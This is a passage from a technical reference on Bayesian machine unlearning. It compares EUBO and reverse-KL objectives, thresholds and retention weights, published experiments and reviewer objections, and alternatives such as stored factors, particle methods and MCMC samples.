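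With rKL, the number of draws acts much like a threshold. In one dimension, the outermost of 100 evenly spaced draws lies 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, which corresponds to λ = 0.04. With a million draws, the corresponding λ is 6 × 10⁻⁶. Setting λ below the value for the number of draws used has no effect on the fit, because no draws fall outside the region. This is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' observation that a small λ does much less harm with rKL than with the EUBO.

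### Why the value outside the region matters

Setting the likelihood to 1 outside the erasure region makes the adjusted target depend on the scale of the erased data's likelihood. Multiplying that likelihood by a constant does not change the estimated target, which is defined only up to scale, but it does change the adjusted target, because the constant applies only inside the region. The consequences below are this reference's own working.

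Suppose a model has 20 parameters, λ is 10⁻⁵ and the erased data have a likelihood of about 10⁻⁴ throughout the erasure region. With rKL, each draw inside the region gets a weight of about 10,000 and each draw outside gets 1. The 29% of draws outside have almost no influence, although the threshold was meant to leave that part of the distribution unchanged. The candidate therefore fits only the inner draws, and its variances are about 16% smaller than those of q(θ|D). The model becomes more certain, even though removing data should normally make it less so.

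For continuous observations, the effect can reverse, because a probability density can exceed 1. In a regression example, Nguyen and colleagues use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, so an observation close to the fitted curve has a density of about 8. Ten such observations have a joint likelihood of about 10⁹, so draws outside the region would have about a billion times the weight of those inside. Changing the data's units would also change the result.

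Dividing the likelihood by its value at the peak of q(θ|D) before applying the threshold would remove the dependence on units. Draws on either side of the threshold would then usually have more similar weights.

The EUBO is less sensitive to the constant in practice, because optimisers usually follow the gradient of the log-likelihood at each draw, and outside the erasure region that gradient is zero whatever the constant. These gradients leave out the jump at the region's edge, so the optimisers do not quite minimise the adjusted EUBO. For class labels, a likelihood of 1 means that the model predicts the erased data perfectly. The exact objective penalises this and favours moving the candidate into the erasure region, but the gradients do not include that effect.

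### A retention weight instead of a threshold

Other researchers control erasure with a weight on the retention term. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and one of them may later ask to withdraw. Gong, Simeone and colleagues (2021), in *Forget-SVGD*, handle such requests by minimising an objective that, in the notation used here, is

E_u[log p(D_e|θ)] + α · KL[u ‖ q(θ|D)]

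Dividing the objective by α does not change which candidate is best. It leaves a weight of one on the retention term and 1/α on the forgetting term, so the target becomes

q(θ|D) / p(D_e|θ)^(1/α)

A retention weight of α = 2 thus divides the full-data posterior by the square root of the likelihood. For ten identical labels, this is the same as erasing five. An α above 1 weakens erasure by the same proportion at every θ, whereas the threshold λ keeps erasure at full strength inside its region and switches it off outside. The gradual path from the previous section, which raises the likelihood to a power t, reaches the same targets as α when t = 1/α.

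Rawat and colleagues use such a weight too. In their method for the Laplace approximation, they look for the peak of the estimated target, with the log-density of the old posterior multiplied by a factor λ_L. Their paper therefore has two lambdas, this weight and the threshold λ_V of Nguyen and colleagues. Larger values of either keep the model closer to where it started.

If the starting posterior is exact, the theorem on deletion rates requires unlearning to use the same weight as training. In ordinary Bayesian inference that weight is α = 1, provided the loss is summed over the erased examples. *Forget-SVGD* instead averages each participant's loss over its N examples, so dividing by the full likelihood requires α = 1/N. If training used the same average and the same α, the training and unlearning terms cancel for any α. *Bayesian Variational Federated Learning and Unlearning in Decentralized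 Networks* (Gong, Simeone and Kang, 2021) also includes α in its training objective, where it acts as a temperature. Both papers set α to 1 in their experiments and do not tune it.

### When the right weight is not one

With an approximate posterior, a different weight can be better. In the two-parameter example, the mean of each parameter after erasure is (this reference's own calculation)

1 − 1/(α(1+k) − 2k)

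and the EUBO has a minimum only if α exceeds 2k/(1+k). The table gives the results for k = 2, where the unweighted method fails.

| α | Mean of each parameter (retraining gives 0) |
|---|---|
| 4/3 or less | no minimum |
| 1.4 | −4 |
| 1.5 | −1 |
| 5/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 |

At α = 5/3, erasure restores the retrained mean, and the divergence from the retrained posterior falls from 1.43 to 0.14. The variance of each parameter is still too small, at 0.56 instead of 1. Setting α too low causes a much larger error than setting it too high. A value about 0.3 too low gives a mean of −4, while one about 0.3 too high gives 0.5, so an operator who is unsure of the right α should choose a larger value.

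The value 5/3 is the factor by which the mean-field posterior overstates the variance of θ₁ + θ₂, the quantity that the erased observation measured. For any Gaussian posterior and a single direction in which q(θ|D) has the right mean, the correct α is likewise the variance under q(θ|D) divided by the variance under the exact posterior. Where q(θ|D) is too narrow, α should be below 1. If a request involves several directions with different ratios, no single α is right for all of them.

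An operator can calculate the lower limit on α in advance by extending the earlier check for a proper target. For squared-error loss and one erased example, α must exceed the variance of the model's prediction under q(θ|D) divided by the noise variance, a ratio that is 4/3 here. The best value, however, depends on the exact posterior and therefore on the remaining data.

We can see this by changing the remaining data without changing anything the operator sees. In each case below, q(θ|D) has mean 1 and precision 3 for each parameter, and the erased observation of θ₁ + θ₂ is 2.5 with precision 2.

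| Correlation of θ₁ and θ₂ under the retrained posterior | Retrained mean of each parameter | α that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 1.83 |

The mean-field posterior discards the correlation, so the operator can't tell the three cases apart. Any rule based only on q(θ|D) and the erased data would return the same α for all three, and that α would be wrong for at least two.

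The logistic example is even more sensitive to α. Erasing ten labels with weight α gives the same target as erasing 10/α labels. The mean is exactly 0 at α = 1.52, which is equivalent to erasing about 6.6 labels. But lowering α from 1.67 to 1.43, which is equivalent to erasing seven labels instead of six, makes the target's peak jump from 1.1 to −1.4. The threshold λ is easier to set here, because reducing it tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, moves the mean only from 0.4 to −0.3.

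### Is there a rule for choosing?

Nguyen and colleagues give no rule for choosing λ. A peer reviewer objected that performance depends crucially on λ and asked for a theoretical guarantee for its selection, but the published paper does not contain one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of setting λ too small and offer rKL as a way to avoid it, since rKL did not need the adjusted likelihood in their experiments.

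Theory does not supply a weight for approximate posteriors either. In the PAC-Bayesian bound that Jose and Simeone derive for the forgetting Lagrangian, the multiplier on the KL term is 1/β, and the bound holds for any positive β, so it gives no basis for choosing one weight over another.

Bermudez and colleagues prove that, for Gibbs algorithms, maximising the loss on the erased data with a KL penalty has the same solution as maximising it under a limit on the KL divergence from the starting distribution. Each penalty weight corresponds to one limit, so an operator could choose how far the model may move instead of choosing α. In the two-parameter example with k = 2, every finite limit corresponds to some α above 4/3, so the candidate can't move arbitrarily far from the starting distribution (this application is the reference's own). The correct limit still depends on the remaining data,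 but a distance may be easier to judge than a weight. For instance, the operator could compare it with how far the posterior moves after retraining without a random group of examples the same size as the erased set.

An operator who still has some of the remaining data could also tune λ or α by checking predictions on that data. These checks would reveal catastrophic unlearning but not under-erasure, so tuning on performance alone favours values that erase too little. Rawat and colleagues warn that tuning hyperparameters with a validation set can itself make unlearning harder. One likely reason is that settings chosen with the help of the erased data still reflect that data after the division.

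Later methods have mostly replaced λ with another setting. *BFU*, a Bayesian method for federated unlearning, introduces an "unlearning rate" that balances forgetting the erased data against remembering the original model, and presents it as a way to adapt to different requests. An extension of BFU treats erasure and accuracy as two separate tasks to limit the loss of accuracy. Unlearning methods for language models require a similar choice of how much weight to give forgetting and retention.

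*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives a more specific result for generative models. The method first changes the sharpness of the model's distribution with a temperature T, where T = 1 means no change, and then uses a classifier to steer the distribution away from the data to be forgotten. Its theory predicts that tempering helps most when the classifier is inaccurate relative to how sharply the forgotten data are concentrated. In an experiment, the temperature with the lowest error on the forgotten data fell as the sample size grew, reaching 1 at 400 samples. Similarly, the best retention weight α in the Gaussian examples approaches 1 as q(θ|D) approaches the exact posterior. In both settings, the right correction depends on the size of an error, which an operator has to estimate first.

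## What do the experiments show?

Nguyen and colleagues tested the two objectives on seven problems, from a one-parameter model to a regression on about two million flights. In most of them, they fitted q(θ|D) to the full data, erased part of the data with each objective, and compared the result with a second variational fit to the remaining data alone. Where both distributions were Gaussian, they could compute the KL divergence between them directly. For classifiers, they instead averaged each model's predictions over 100 parameter draws, computed the KL divergence from the retrained model's predictions at every training input, and reported the average separately for the erased and the remaining data.

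The baseline is the same divergence for q(θ|D), the model before any data is erased. If an unlearned model's divergence is above the baseline, unlearning has moved it further from the retrained model.

### Three small examples

The first experiment uses the gamma distribution from the previous section, whose shape is the only unknown parameter. Nguyen and colleagues erased the smallest five of its 20 samples, which should raise the estimated shape. The EUBO does well at λ = 0.001, but at λ = 10⁻²⁰ its candidate is a tall, narrow spike, and at λ = 0 much of the candidate's mass lies at values too large to appear in the published plot. The rKL candidate stays fairly close to the retrained posterior even at λ = 0.

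The second experiment is a linear regression on the curve y = 2x³ − 3x² + x, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. The four coefficients have an exact Gaussian posterior, but the experiment deliberately approximates it with independent Gaussians so that q(θ|D) contains an error. The erased points lie close together, so they are informative about one part of the curve. The table gives the KL divergence from the candidate to the retrained variational posterior, which is 0.1170 with nothing erased.

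| λ | EUBO | rKL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1143 | 0.1012 |
| 0.1 | 0.0899 | 0.0600 |
| 0 | 266.68 | 0.0158 |

At λ = 0, rKL closes about 86% of the gap between the original model and the retrained posterior, while the EUBO ends up more than 2,000 times as far from the retrained posterior as the original model was. Curves drawn from the EUBO's candidate reach values of minus several hundred, although the data lie roughly between −0.5 and 0.5. Squared-error loss combined with ignored correlations can make the estimated target improper. If it was improper here, the figure of 266.68 reflects only where the optimiser stopped.

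The two positive thresholds are high enough to prevent most of the erasure. With four parameters, λ = 0.5 leaves about 15% of the draws from q(θ|D) in the erasure region (this reference's calculation), and rKL closes 14% of the gap. A threshold of 0.001 would have put 99% of the draws in the erasure region, but the table has no value between 0 and 0.1. The table therefore shows how badly the EUBO can fail on this problem, but not how well it could do with a suitable λ.

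The third example came from a reviewer's request for a posterior with several peaks. Nguyen and colleagues took an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means 0 and 2 and variance 1, and chose the likelihood of the erased data so that the retrained posterior is exactly N(0, 1). Both objectives succeed without a threshold.

| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate posterior, nothing erased | 1.004 | 1.390 |
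| EUBO, λ = 0 | 0.060 | 1.000 |
| rKL, λ = 0 | 0.062 | 1.018 |
| Retrained posterior | 0 | 1 |

By this reference's calculation, the divergence from the retrained posterior falls from 0.64 to about 0.002 with either objective. But the example is easier than it looks, because this posterior has a single, flat-topped peak. Two equal Gaussians with variance 1 form separate peaks only if their means are more than 2 apart. Over-erasure comes from dividing by likelihoods close to zero, and the likelihood here, 1 + e^(2θ−2), never falls below 1.

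### From random erasure to a whole class

The moon data are blue and yellow points in two interlocking crescents. The classifier is a sparse Gaussian process for a function f, with 20 chosen inputs, and q(θ|D) is a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. Nguyen and colleagues used this model to study how the choice of erased data affects the result.

The experiments compared four requests to erase data, ranked by I. This is the entropy of the retrained posterior minus that of the full-data posterior, both computed from variational fits. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For Gaussians, e^I is the factor by which the posterior's volume grows when the data are removed. It is about 1.3 for the random request and 47 for the request to remove the whole yellow class.

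| Erased data | I | EUBO, λ = 10⁻⁹ | EUBO, λ = 0 | rKL, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random points | 0.27 | better than baseline | worse than baseline, but error still tiny | close to retraining |
| 30 yellow points | 1.59 | good | worse than baseline | much better than baseline |
| 40 yellow points | 2.06 | good | worse than baseline | much better than baseline |
| All 50 yellow points | 3.86 | better than baseline, but not good | useless | better than baseline, but not good |

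The two requests erase the 30 and 40 yellow points furthest to the right, which removes part of the boundary between the classes. For both, the EUBO at λ = 10⁻⁹ comes closer to the retrained predictions than rKL does at the same λ. Nguyen and colleagues still prefer rKL at λ = 0 because it is more robust. So rKL's advantage is that it avoids damage when λ is too small, though the EUBO can be more accurate with a well-chosen λ.

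For the random request, the baseline is only about 0.002 on the remaining data and 0.004 on the erased data, so there was almost nothing to unlearn, and leaving the model unchanged would have been nearly correct.

The last request shows the drawback of rKL's robustness, which is that the model can still predict yellow after all the yellow points are erased. The published contour plots show the mean of f for each model, with positive values favouring yellow. In the original model the mean reaches 3, a 95% probability of yellow. After retraining without any yellow points it is negative everywhere, so the model predicts blue everywhere, though in places with a probability of only about 65%. After rKL it still reaches 2, an 88% probability of yellow. The EUBO at λ = 0 predicts blue everywhere, as retraining does, but the mean falls as low as −10, where the probability of blue is close to 100%.

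Judged by predicted labels alone, the "useless" EUBO model agrees with the retrained model and the usable rKL model does not (this comparison is this report's reading of the plots). The KL divergence ranks the two models the other way because it heavily penalizes false certainty. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that with such informative data, rKL remains usable by staying close to q(θ|D), so it unlearns less.

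I is also an incomplete measure of how hard a request is, because it reflects changes in the posterior's spread but not in its mean. In linear regression with known noise, the spread doesn't depend on the observed outputs, so I would be the same for a badly mislabelled example as for one that fits the curve.

### Random erasure on real data

The banknote data set has four features for each of 1,372 images of genuine and forged notes. The model is a logistic regression with five parameters, each with a prior variance of 100. Nguyen and colleagues erased 412 randomly chosen notes, or 30% of the data. This hardly changes the correct predictions, and the baseline is about 0.001. Moving a probability from 50% to about 52% produces a divergence of that size.

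When q(θ|D) is a multivariate Gaussian and λ is small, the EUBO gives a useless model. The rKL model remains useful, but its divergence is close to the baseline, so it is about as far from the retrained model as if nothing had been erased. This Gaussian has a full covariance matrix, so ignored correlations can't explain the EUBO's failure. The skew of logistic posteriors, which ruined the ten-label example earlier, is a more likely cause.

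When normalizing flows replace the Gaussians, both objectives unlearn well. Flows can represent skew, so this result supports the view that the quality of q(θ|D) matters more than the order of the KL divergence. However, the differences are only about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, and averaging over 100 draws adds noise. If the predicted probability for a note varies by 0.1 from draw to draw, sampling error alone produces a divergence of about 0.0004 between two identical models, by this reference's estimate.

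The experiment erases 10,000 randomly chosen images from Fashion MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The classifier is a neural network with three hidden layers. Only the 650 weights and biases of its output layer are uncertain, and their approximate posterior uses independent Gaussians. The baseline is about 0.1. For λ of 10⁻⁹ and above, neither objective achieves much, for the reason given in the previous section. At λ = 0, rKL improves on the baseline, while the EUBO does worse than the baseline.

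Nguyen and colleagues report predictions for individual images. The table gives the most probable class under each model at λ = 0. The first image comes from the test set and the others from the remaining training data.

| True class | Original | Retrained | rKL | EUBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | T-shirt, 50% | shirt, 72% | shirt, 52% | sneaker, 100% |
| Ankle boot | ankle boot, 81% | sneaker, 100% | sneaker, 64% | pullover, 100% |
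| Ankle boot | ankle boot, 71% | sneaker, 51% | sneaker, 96% | dress, 100% |
| T-shirt | T-shirt, 65% | shirt, 99% | T-shirt, 57% | sneaker, 100% |
| Shirt | shirt, 82% | pullover, 69% | shirt, 79% | ankle boot, 100% |

The EUBO model makes confident but absurd predictions in every row. The rKL model's predictions usually shift in the same direction as retraining but not as far, though in the third row they shift further. These images were presumably picked because the original and retrained models disagree about them, which is rare.

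Over all 10,000 test images, rKL's predictions match the retrained model's on 99.34% and the original model's on 99.22%. Every image in the second group is also in the first, so rKL matches only the retrained model on 12 images and matches neither model on 66. The original and retrained models must differ on those 12 images and may or may not differ on the 66, so they agree on between 99.22% and 99.88% of the test set. The original model, with nothing erased, could therefore match the retrained model's labels better than rKL does, but the published figures are not enough to determine whether it does.

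The retrained model is also a flawed benchmark, because the network's other layers stay fixed during both unlearning and retraining. For images of this size, those layers contain about 125,000 weights and biases, 99.5% of the total. If they were trained on the full data, as the set-up suggests, the "retrained" model still keeps much of what the network learned from the erased images.

Replacing the independent Gaussians with a full covariance matrix lowers the baseline, and both objectives improve relative to it. Nguyen and colleagues gave this result in reply to a reviewer who pointed out that no experiment supported the claim that flows would help this network too.

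### Two million flights

The largest data set records about two million flights. The experiment erases 100,000 of them from a sparse Gaussian process with 50 chosen inputs. The table gives the KL divergence from the candidate to the retrained variational posterior, which is 4344.09 with nothing erased. It also shows how much of that gap each method closes, as calculated for this reference.

| λ | EUBO | Gap closed | rKL | Gap closed |
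|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹¹ | 2194.49 | 49% | 418.42 | 90% |
| 10⁻¹³ | 1943.00 | 55% | 367.12 | 92% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1384.96 | 68% | 543.45 | 87% |
| 0 | 2629.71 | 39% | 455.11 | 90% |

This is the clearest win for rKL, whose worst result is far better than the EUBO's best. But the EUBO at λ = 0 improves on the original model, so the EUBO without a threshold doesn't always collapse. rKL also does better at λ = 10⁻¹³ than without a threshold, which goes against the advice to use rKL and ignore λ. However, rKL's four results follow no clear trend, and each is a single number with no estimate of variation between runs.

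An earlier version of the experiment gives some idea of that variation. In their reply to the reviewers, Nguyen and colleagues reported results only for λ = 0, which were 1697.25 for the EUBO and 455.65 for rKL. The rKL figure barely changed before publication, while the EUBO figure rose by 55%. With the earlier figure, the EUBO would do better at λ = 0 than at 10⁻¹¹ or 10⁻¹³. The reason for the change is unknown, but the change is consistent with the earlier finding that the EUBO's result can depend heavily on when the optimiser stops.

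Even the best result is far from retraining. If its divergence of 367 is spread evenly over 50 dimensions and comes entirely from errors in the means, each mean is off by almost four standard deviations. In a well-specified model, erasing a random 5% of the data should produce a divergence of roughly 1 (both calculations are this reference's own). The baseline is above 4,000, which suggests that the erased flights were far from a random sample, that the model fits the data poorly, or that the two variational fits had not fully converged.

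### A network that loses its middle

Rawat and colleagues tested a harder unlearning request. They drew 300 noisy points from a sine wave, fitted a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, and then erased the 200 points in the central region, leaving a cluster of 50 on each side. Retraining on those clusters shifts the predicted curve in the gap and widens its error bars, because the model no longer has data there.

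The experiments test the EUBO on a variational posterior and the paper's own Laplace method on a Laplace approximation, both with independent Gaussians. The paper reports the results as plots, without summary numbers. With a small retention weight, the Laplace method shifts the curve slightly and raises the uncertainty in the gap, and both changes are in the right direction. The EUBO moves the curve more, but its error bars remain too narrow, as they were in the variational fit before erasure. At a small λ, its curve also misses the second cluster of remaining points, which nobody asked to erase.

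This is independent evidence that the EUBO can fail on a small neural network when the erased data are informative. Rawat and colleagues did not run rKL, so their results don't show how it would perform. They also erased two thirds of the data, far more than in the case Nguyen and colleagues had in mind, where a few examples are removed from a large data set.

### The reviewers' objections

*Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, by Nguyen and colleagues, appeared at NeurIPS. Its meta-review describes the four reviewers as "all on the fence" but recommends the paper for its fresh and relevant topic. Most of the reviewers' doubts concerned the experiments.

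Two reviewers objected that the models were too small. Unlearning is supposed to avoid the heavy computation of retraining, and one reviewer noted that models this small take little computation to retrain. The same reviewer worried that Gaussian posteriors struggled even on these problems. Nguyen and colleagues replied that their methods use only q(θ|D) and the erased data, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the full data set, and they added the airline experiment. They conceded that performance depends on the quality of the approximate posterior. The new experiment partly answers the objection because it has far more data than the others, but its model still has only 50 uncertain values. No experiment in the paper uses a large network with uncertainty in every layer.

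One reviewer noted the lack of a comparison with other unlearning methods. The reply was that no suitable method existed, because earlier ones worked with a single setting of the parameters rather than an approximate posterior. That was a fair description of the field in 2020, but it doesn't rule out a comparison, because the experiments score classifiers by their predictions, which those earlier methods make too.

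Another reviewer asked whether the EUBO decreases steadily during optimisation. Nguyen and colleagues added plots for the linear regression in which the EUBO falls while the ELBO for the remaining data rises, during both unlearning and retraining. The two bounds should move in opposite directions because their sum is constant. The reviewer also asked how many times each experiment had been run. The shaded bands in the published graphs show how the divergence varies between inputs, not between runs.

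A reviewer proposed the linear regression because its exact retrained posterior is known, so the test need not rely on a variational fit. Nguyen and colleagues replied that the predictions after unlearning differ from the exact ones but resemble those of variational retraining. The published table compares the candidates only with the variational fit. That is good enough for an operator who would have retrained with the same approximation, since unlearning gives them what retraining would have, but not for someone who wants to know what the remaining data support.

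The experiments can't show whether a method without guarantees satisfies a legal right to erasure, because none of them includes an attack that tries to detect or recover the erased data. They also don't test a series of erasure requests. For that case, Nguyen and colleagues suggest pooling the erased data from every request and unlearning it all together from the original q(θ|D), so that errors don't accumulate from one request to the next. But the pooled set keeps growing, and they expect good results only while it stays small or redundant.

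### Larger tests since then

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CRFU*, tested larger networks and compared several unlearning methods. They planted a backdoor in 6% of the training images and then erased those images, using methods including variational Bayesian unlearning (VBU), a method based on the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), and their own method, CRFU, which removes information about the erased data from the network's internal representation. The classifiers were five-layer networks for the first two data sets below and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, for the other two.

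| Data set | Retrained | VBU | Hessian | CRFU | Time for VBU | Time for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.6% | 93.0% | 88.0% | 94.7% | 0.2 s | 41 s |
| Fashion MNIST | 88.6% | 81.0% | 76.1% | 83.0% | 2.0 s | 179 s |
| CIFAR10 | 86.7% | 74.2% | 74.3% | 75.2% | 0.8 s | 519 s |
| STL-10 | 61.7% | 50.4% | 50.5% | 52.7% | 10.6 s | 467 s |

The percentages are accuracy on test images. VBU is 44 to 670 times as fast as retraining but loses 5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy. Whether a 12-point loss counts as catastrophic unlearning depends on how one interprets "considerably worse". CRFU loses slightly less accuracy and the Hessian method loses as much or more, so the problem is not limited to the variational approach.

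The comparison reports VBU in a single column, without separating the EUBO from rKL. Wang and colleagues also stopped each method once the backdoor worked on no more than 2% of the erased images, because further unlearning would have damaged the model. The scores therefore describe models that had not yet reached the minimum of their objectives. In their own method, the stopping time mattered much less when forgetting had a smaller weight. With a weight of 0.01 on CIFAR10, the backdoor disappeared within ten epochs, while accuracy on the remaining data held up for 150 epochs. With a weight of 1, catastrophic unlearning began soon after the backdoor disappeared.

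Surprisingly, erasing a backdoored set of only 2% of the data reduced accuracy more than erasing larger backdoored sets. Wang and colleagues explain that the smaller set implants the backdoor less deeply, so most of what the network learned from those images is valid, and unlearning removes it along with the backdoor.

A vanished backdoor is also weak evidence that a model has forgotten the images themselves. *TAPE* (Wang, Liu and Tian, 2025) tracked an approximate unlearning run on MNIST. When the backdoor's success rate had dropped to zero, the model still classified about 80% of the ordinary erased images correctly. Accuracy on new test images was about the same, so this figure alone doesn't prove that the model remembered the erased ones. It does show that triggers disappear much sooner than what the model learned from ordinary examples.

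Their proposed audit looks at the change in a model's outputs instead. The person who requested deletion queries the model before and after, and a second network tries to reconstruct the erased images from the difference. They tested this on four unlearning methods, including VBU, and reconstruction worked better for a single erased image than for 20. A close reconstruction shows that the update removed something specific to that image, but it can't show that the model now matches a retrained one. Anyone else who queried the model at both times can compute the same difference, so the erased images can leak to them too. This leak also occurs with SISA, a method that retrains part of the model from scratch, so such an attack would not by itself distinguish poor unlearning from exact unlearning.

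## Can over-erasure be avoided by keeping more from training?

Both objectives divide the approximate posterior by the exact likelihood of the erased data, although that posterior reflects the likelihood only approximately. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet suggested in 2020 that unlearning might improve if the operator kept information about this mismatch during training. Other methods do store extra information, such as each data owner's fitted contribution or thousands of samples from the exact posterior.

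### Subtracting what each owner added

Partitioned variational inference trains one model on data from several owners without pooling the data. It writes the approximate posterior as the prior times one factor per owner:

q(θ) = p₀(θ) · t₁(θ) · … · t_K(θ)

The factor t_k approximates the likelihood of owner k's data. During training, the owners take turns updating q. Owner k divides t_k out of the current q, multiplies the result by the exact likelihood of its data, and fits a new q to that product. It then multiplies t_k by the ratio of the new q to the old one.

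Suppose the prior and the factors all belong to one exponential family, such as the Gaussians. Each is then proportional to exp(ηᵀs(θ)), where s(θ) is a fixed list of functions and η holds the natural parameters. For a Gaussian, these amount to the precision and the precision times the mean. Multiplying densities adds their natural parameters, so Gong and colleagues, in their paper on decentralised networks, delete owner k's data by subtraction:

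η = η₀ + η₁ + … + η_K, and after deletion η − η_k

This removes exactly the part of the fitted approximation assigned to that owner. If the prior and the likelihood have matching forms, as in the coin example, each factor is its owner's exact likelihood, so the result equals the retrained posterior.

In other models, the result can differ from retraining because the owners' factors depend on one another. When training has converged with α = 1, the update rule of Gong and colleagues implies

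η_k = −∇_μ E_q[L_k(θ)]

where L_k is owner k's loss and μ is the average of s(θ) under q. That average uses the full-data q, so the factors of the remaining owners still carry some influence from the erased data. Retraining would refit them without it.

Two examples worked out for this reference show how much this matters. In the first, two parameters have independent N(0, 1) priors, and two owners each hold an observation of θ₁ + θ₂ with precision 1. The remaining observation is 0 and the erased one is 5. The second is the logistic example with ten positive labels, each from a different owner. Eight of the labels are erased. The table gives the mean of each parameter, using variational Gaussian fits throughout.

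| Example | Before erasure | Retraining | Stored factors | EUBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two observations of a sum | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Eight of ten labels | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1.8 |

Subtraction still erases slightly too much, but far less than the EUBO does. It also cannot produce an improper distribution in linear or logistic regression. For a Gaussian q, the precision of a converged factor is the average curvature of the owner's loss. This curvature is never negative in these models, so at least the prior's precision remains after any deletion. If the remaining owners still have their data, they can correct the leftover error by updating their factors again.

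Each owner's factor takes as many numbers to store as q, which for a mean-field network is two per weight. A service with a million users could not practically store a factor for each of them. It could store one factor per group of users, but then subtraction could only remove whole groups.

Gong and colleagues tested subtraction with ten owners on a one-parameter model whose prior and likelihood do not match. The model passed between devices at random, and the departing owner subtracted its factor when the model arrived. By their formulas, subtraction on a fully connected network takes about 9 steps on average, compared with about 22 for one full round of retraining. After the subtraction, the divergence from the exact retrained posterior dropped to the level that retraining eventually reached. The test is weak evidence about larger models, because a one-parameter model has no correlations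 between parameters for the factors to miss.

### When stored statistics are exact

Linear regression with Gaussian noise needs no approximate factors. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) uses it for the last layer of a large pre-trained network whose other layers stay fixed. The last layer's posterior depends on the data only through two matrices, one that sums the products of the features with each other and one that sums the products of the features with the labels. Deletion subtracts the erased examples' share of both, so the posterior equals the retrained one after any number of additions and deletions. With 1,000 features, the larger matrix has a million entries, however many examples there are. The guarantee covers only the last layer, so anything the pre-trained network itself learned from the erased data remains.

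*A Unified Framework for Training-Dataset Aggregation and Exact Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends exact deletion to Gibbs algorithms trained by several clients. A server raises each client's distribution to a suitable power, multiplies the results and rescales the product. This gives the Gibbs distribution for all the data together, and exact unlearning can start from there. Such distributions are hard to represent in practice because they rarely have a usable closed form for a neural network.

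### Particles instead of a Gaussian

*Forget-SVGD*, by Gong and colleagues, represents q by a set of parameter settings called particles. It builds on Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which moves the particles in small, repeated steps. Each step pulls them towards higher density under the target and pushes them apart so that they do not all collapse onto a peak. Particles can therefore represent skew, correlations and several peaks.

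To forget an owner's data, the method moves the particles towards

q(θ) · exp(L_k(θ)/α) / t_k(θ)

Here t_k starts from random particles when unlearning begins, not from the factor kept from training. It then tracks what unlearning has already changed, so that a second visit to the same owner does not erase the data twice. *Forget-SVGD* therefore still divides by the exact likelihood, and any protection against over-erasure has to come from a more accurate q.

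The tails of q remain a weak point. The method evaluates q's density by averaging small Gaussian bumps, one centered on each particle. Beyond the outermost particle, how fast the density falls depends on the width of the bumps, not on the data. By this reference's calculation, with the published width, erasing one squared-error observation with a precision above about 3.6 would make the target improper in one dimension.

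The test on Gaussian mixtures has one parameter, 500 particles and two owners. The likelihood of the erased data is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 4, and the retrained posterior has peaks near −3 and 3. *Forget-SVGD* comes closer to this posterior than a method that fits a single Gaussian, which cannot represent two peaks. But this is a mild test of over-erasure, because the erased likelihood at −3 is 14% of its maximum.

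For MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, each of five owners held 100 images from two of the ten classes. *Forget-SVGD* removed the data of the owner with the 2s and 4s in about 40 iterations, 25 times faster than retraining. Accuracy on those digits fell to zero, and accuracy on the others held up. No other owner had any 2s or 4s, so a correctly retrained model and an over-erased one should both fail on them, and the test cannot detect over-erasure. The hidden layer, which contains 99% of the weights, had also learned from all five owners' images and stayed fixed.

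Sending all the particles to a server takes far more communication than sending one model. In *Compressed Particle-Based Federated Bayesian Learning and Unlearning*, Gong, Simeone and Kang (2022) send only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits each. Groups of particles can share one list of the weights that changed, so fewer bits are needed to identify those weights.

They tested this on Fashion MNIST with 40 particles and a budget of one bit or half a bit per weight in each iteration, compared with 1,280 bits per weight for sending the particles as ordinary 32-bit numbers. Unlearning was still much faster than retraining. At half a bit, changing the compression setting so that more particles shared the list lowered accuracy on the erased classes further, as intended, but also affected the other classes.

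### Samples from the exact posterior

The approximate density can be avoided altogether by sampling from the exact posterior with MCMC and storing the samples. Nguyen, Oikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo-Based Machine Unlearning*, call their method MCU and the stored samples a candidate set. With each sample θ, they store

h(θ) = log p(D|θ) + log p(θ)

MCMC computes this number anyway to decide whether to accept a sample. When a request arrives, the operator subtracts the log-likelihood of the erased data:

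g(θ) = h(θ) − log p(D_e|θ) = log p(θ|D_r) + constant

The result ranks the samples by their exact density under the retrained posterior, without using the remaining data. The operator can return the highest-ranked sample, or weight every sample by 1/p(D_e|θ) and use the weighted set.

These are the same weights as in rKL, but the samples come from the exact posterior, as in cross-validation. More samples therefore bring the result closer to retraining, if MCMC has explored the posterior properly.

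A limited number of samples can still cause under-erasure if the retrained posterior lies outside their range. MCU can therefore also use an enlarged set, drawn from a flattened distribution proportional to (p(D|θ)p(θ))^a, where a (α in the paper) is between 0 and 1. For a Gaussian posterior, a = 0.1 makes the samples about 3.2 times as spread out. The weights become exp(g(θ) − a·h(θ)) to correct for the flattening.

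In the earlier example with very informative erased data, retraining gives a mean of 0. With 100 evenly spaced draws, flattening with a = 0.01 brings the mean closer to that value, from 2.92 to 0.85 (this reference's calculation).

The number of draws that flattening requires rises steeply with the number of parameters, because most of the spread-out samples get almost no weight. For a Gaussian posterior with d parameters, one effective sample takes about (a(2 − a))^(−d/2) draws, even if nothing is erased. With a = 0.1 and nine parameters, 10,000 draws give about six effective samples. This calculation is also this reference's own.

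### Does MCU avoid catastrophic unlearning?

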